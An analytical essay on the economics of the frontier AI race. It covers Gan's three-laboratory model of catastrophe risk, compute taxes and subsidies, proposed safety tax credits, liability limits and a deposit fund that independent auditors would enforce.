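Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a way to estimate the stakes by modelling three laboratories that divide their compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three. If none happens, one of them wins a prize for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves its odds. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

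The danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but also means spending longer at each level. Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which an 18-month race carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The results illustrate that scenario and are not forecasts.

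| | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each must put 25% of compute into safety instead of 5% | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| A common limit that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common limit with no maximum delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

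Forcing the laboratories to do five times as much safety research makes them race faster, because it makes speed less dangerous without changing the reward for it. (The 16-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.) If the laboratories kept the same 25 per cent safety share but moved at a common pace, the risk would be 4.1 per cent. Gan concludes that the accord, which audits safety effort, can lower the risk but will not slow the race.

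The contrast between 53.6 and 4.1 per cent depends on a drastic slowdown, though. A common rule with no maximum delay almost stops capability research and stretches the period to nearly six years. If governments and investors would accept only one extra year, the common limit reduces the risk to 47 per cent, which is not much lower than the safety requirement achieves without any limit on speed. A realistic programme would probably include both the common limit and the safety requirement.

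The laboratories race so hard because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates and hopes to take the prize from the others. At the racing pace, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Discounting and the neglected danger only explain why a laboratory would refuse a month that lowered it by less than 0.0075, and Gan attributes the rest of their reluctance to delay to the contest. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common pace, but removing it after the laboratories take full account of the danger they create closes only the last 39 per cent. The average of these two figures is 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per cent if the race carries a 25 per cent risk to begin with.

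So the contest causes most of the excess speed only if the danger is high. Part of the result also follows from Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research. The more robust lesson is that a levy has to offset both what a laboratory takes from its rivals and the harm it ignores.

### The race as a three-player dilemma

Gan's formulas also show which game the laboratories are playing. The next table applies them to a case where each laboratory can either race at 50 per cent or keep to the 7.7 per cent limit that adds a year. Values are scaled so that a laboratory has a value of 100 when all three keep to the limit.

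| The other two laboratories | Value if this one keeps to the limit | Value if this one races | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the limit | 100 | 106.5 | 6.5 |
| One keeps to it, one races | 65 | 70 | 5 |
| Both race | 46 | 49 | 3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the others do, yet all three would be worth about twice as much if they all held back. The gain from racing is small compared with the loss from all three racing, because a laboratory that breaks the limit raises the chance of losing everything as well as its own chance of winning.

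A reliable levy of more than 6.5 would make restraint dominant, so the laboratories would not need to trust one another. A levy of 4 would leave two laboratories racing and one holding back, because each would hold back if both rivals raced but not if one of them kept to the limit. As in the earlier Chicken games, no smaller levy would make it enough to assure each laboratory that the others will hold back.

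One laboratory does little to reduce the risk by slowing down alone. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down. When one laboratory in Gan's model slows to the common pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound every laboratory.

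Gan finds one remedy that needs no payments, which is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would slow to the common pace. In practice, however, companies publish after a delay and keep some work private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

### When dearer compute makes AI less safe

Compute is much easier to observe than research, so a government might tax it in the hope of improving safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models when such a tax would help. In the model, each developer buys compute and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but may also make its system's safety harder to achieve.

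Let X*ₛ* and X*ₚ* be the compute a developer spends on safety and on performance. Its performance is proportional to X*ₚ* raised to the power β. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

X*ₛ*^α × X*ₚ*^(−θβ).

α measures how well safety improves with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of a safe outcome change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, increasing both kinds of spending in proportion makes disaster more likely.

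For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely exactly when θ exceeds α/β. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, a developer that halves both kinds of spending raises its odds of avoiding disaster by 41 per cent. If θ is instead 0.5, the same cut lowers those odds by 16 per cent, because the lost safety work matters more than the lost performance. A tax on compute can therefore help or harm, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured well. A tax on capability research alone would avoid this problem, but the government would again have to see what the chips were being used for.

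Subsidies for compute are no easier to target. In the model, if one developer gets a large enough subsidy, its rivals can barely compete and it can spend heavily on safety, so the chance of a safe outcome approaches certainty. A small subsidy often makes the outcome less safe if it goes to a developer only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals, but usually makes it safer if that developer is much more worried. The model assumes a fixed prize and a fixed set of developers, so it shows that small subsidies can backfire more reliably than it identifies which company to subsidise.

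Weak regulation can backfire for other reasons too. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a developer of a general-purpose system and a business that adapts it for a particular use. In their model, a weak safety standard that applied only to the adapting business could make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

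In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of racing firms, the effect of resources depends on the number of competitors. When more firms compete, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. When there are few, giving them more resources can do more for safety than restricting them, because they can spend on both speed and safety. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, told UChicago Harris that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In Gan's baseline, reducing the number of racing laboratories from three to two lowers the risk from 75 per cent to 53 per cent, about the same reduction as the 25 per cent safety requirement achieves with three.

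That counts against Gomez's side of the cartel argument, because letting in more competitors could be dangerous. But these models leave out what customers lose when two companies control the technology. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a publicly supported project that puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private competitors to be more cautious. A levy could fund such a project.

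### Putting safety into the tax code

In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose to do most of this through ordinary taxes. They estimate that laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They would give companies a tax credit for safety research, encourage customers to buy secure products, and take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

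The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a related proposal for a 25 per cent credit. In the running example, a lone shortcut gains a firm 1 unit. The credit offsets that gain only if safe conduct involves at least 4 units more qualifying spending than a shortcut. To make safe conduct dominant, the difference would have to be 12 units. The credit is therefore most useful for precautions that are expensive but take little time. If skipping a test gains a company a month on a rival, the credit for running it covers a quarter of the test's cost but doesn't compensate for the lost month.

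The rule about who qualifies also rewards uneven spending. According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), a company would have to spend more than in the previous year to qualify. A company that spent 12 units every year would never qualify, while one that alternated between 10 and 14 would spend the same amount over time and qualify every second year. An average of several earlier years would be a better baseline, and a fixed baseline would be better still.

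The more serious danger is that companies could relabel existing work as qualifying research. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight kinds of qualifying research, including data privacy, governance and alignment (making systems act in line with human values), and a company could fit much of its existing work under those headings. The existing research credit already leads to disputes over what qualifies. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* discusses a rule meant to stop companies from claiming a credit for renting their own computers back to themselves. The rule may also exclude computing capacity they rent from someone else.

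*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, relies on compulsory documentation, industry benchmarks and the tax agency's experience with research claims to address relabelling. The agency can check that a company paid its researchers. Judging whether their work made a model safer is much harder, and the benchmarks would have to come from the industry that claims the credit.

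The 2025 memo's requirement to publish may be the better safeguard. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would have to show its rivals the results, and in a race those results are worth more than a quarter of their cost. But some security research is dangerous to publish. An agency could let independent reviewers read such work in private, but a company would then lose less by mislabelling capability research.

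The penalties in the 2025 draft are closer to the fines discussed earlier. TaxProf Blog describes surcharges for preventable risks and the recovery of past tax benefits after a significant safety failure. Recovery alone is a weak deterrent. If a failure comes to light in 30 per cent of cases when a company takes shortcuts and 5 per cent when it acts safely, the threat of losing 1 unit of past credits makes acting safely worth only 0.25 units more to the company. The money would go to independent safety research, so at least it would not return to the companies that paid it.

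Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that a credit need not make American companies fall behind China, because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. That is an advantage over a tax on speed, and it makes the credit easier to pass. If Gan is right, it is also the credit's main weakness, because a policy that doesn't change the reward for speed leaves most of the race in place. The credit also carries some competitive disadvantage, since researchers and chips that work on safety can't do something else at the same time. Arbel goes further in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026), which argues that the contest with China is not a race and not worth running. If so, the government could tax speed directly, but few in Washington seem to agree.

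### Damage larger than the company

Developers can be made to pay for accidents only up to the value of what they own. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker 2026) discusses an example in which somebody uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was then worth about $800 billion, so it could pay for at most 16 per cent of the damage.

A pool like the one for American nuclear reactors would not close the gap. If the accord's six signatories split the bill equally, each would owe about $833 billion, more than Anthropic's entire value at the time. A pool could cover smaller accidents, perhaps up to tens of billions of dollars, and ensure that victims received something. But with equal shares, the company responsible would pay only a sixth of the cost, so premiums would have to depend on inspectors' findings, as they partly do at the nuclear operators'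 own insurer.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of the race, gives a reason not to dismiss liability altogether. It assumes that survivable and unsurvivable disasters have the same cause, a system whose aims differ from its makers'. A developer about to release such a system cannot tell which kind of disaster it risks. If fear of paying for the survivable kind makes it hold back, it avoids both. The argument fails if the two kinds require different precautions, for example if a developer can prevent small failures without addressing the cause of large ones.

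### A deposit fund put to the test

Hassabis's standards body would collect money from its members and inspect their work, so it could also hold deposits. Suppose three laboratories each left a deposit with it and promised to keep to the research limit that adds a year. The body would keep part of a laboratory's deposit if inspectors found that the laboratory had exceeded the limit. The companies have not proposed this arrangement, which adds to their plan the two things the accord lacks, a penalty and a speed limit.

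The figures below assume that Gan's baseline is right and that each laboratory is worth $800 billion when all three comply. They also assume that the body collects the penalty as soon as inspectors report a breach and that it judges each laboratory once.

**Size.** A laboratory that races alone gains 6.5 per cent of its value, or about $52 billion. The expected penalty for racing has to exceed the expected penalty for complying by at least that much.

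**Detection.** The penalty depends heavily on how good the inspectors are.

| | Ordinary audits | Inspectors with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a finding if the laboratory races | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of a finding if it complies | 5% | 2% |
| Penalty needed | $208 billion | $67 billion |
| Average loss of a laboratory that complies | $10.4 billion | $1.3 billion |

The error rates are guesses, but the lower ones are plausible for a breach this large. A laboratory that used half its compute for research instead of 8 per cent would have to hide a lot of activity for many months. It would be much harder to detect a laboratory that used 50 per cent when the limit was 40.

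**Ability to pay.** A penalty of $208 billion is about a quarter of a laboratory's value, and $67 billion is about 8 per cent. Even the smaller sum would be hard to deposit in cash, and the capital would cost $3.3 billion a year at 5 per cent. A laboratory could instead pledge newly issued shares, which an independent trustee would sell after a breach. The trustee should be separate from the body that judges the case, so that the judges gain nothing by finding a breach. If the body could collect only at the end of the period, there would be a 59 per cent chance that a catastrophe came before a laboratory that raced had to pay. Even with perfect inspectors, the penalty would then have to be about $126 billion.

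**Participation.** If one laboratory stays out and races, the two members are each worth 65 on the earlier scale and the outsider is worth 106.5. Neither member gains by leaving, because the remaining member would then race too and all three would be worth 49. The outsider doesn't gain by joining, because its worth would fall to 100. A fund with two of the three laboratories is therefore stable, but the risk is 59 per cent, compared with 47 per cent if all three joined. As with the climate agreements, a clause requiring all three to join would not be believable, since two laboratories would rather go ahead without the third than give up the fund.

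Developers' response to weaker commitments suggests that getting them to join would be the hardest test for a levy or fund. In November, ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to some independent testing and early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere were among them, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. A licence that required membership could bring in American companies but would not reach foreign ones.

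The best argument for the fund is that it could save far more than it costs. On these assumptions, each laboratory is worth about $410 billion more if all three comply than if all three race. Even with ordinary audits, a careful laboratory would lose only about $10 billion to false findings. Because the penalty makes compliance each laboratory's best choice whatever the others do, they could join without trusting each other. They would also be paying for something their leaders say they want.

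The best argument against such a fund is that its value depends on a danger that neither the companies nor the public can measure. If the race carries little risk, a fund that limits research lets the leading companies spend less on new products without worrying that another will overtake them, which is close to what Gomez fears. If the race is as dangerous as in Gan's baseline, one outsider in another country undoes a large part of the benefit and also takes the lead. The fund may also fail when it matters most. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying research slows the early race but makes the final stage less stable, when a laboratory close to winning has the most to gain from breaking away. A deposit set for an ordinary month might then be too small to deter it.

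An inexpensive trial of the auditors that the companies are due to hire by the end of December could reduce some of this uncertainty before any money depends on them. Someone independent would plant violations in a laboratory's records and systems, mix them with clean cases, and count how many violations the auditors found and how many clean cases they wrongly flagged. Replacing the guessed error rates with these measured ones would show whether the necessary deposit was nearer to $67 billion or $208 billion. If the auditors flagged the planted violations hardly more often than the clean cases, no deposit the companies could afford would be large enough.
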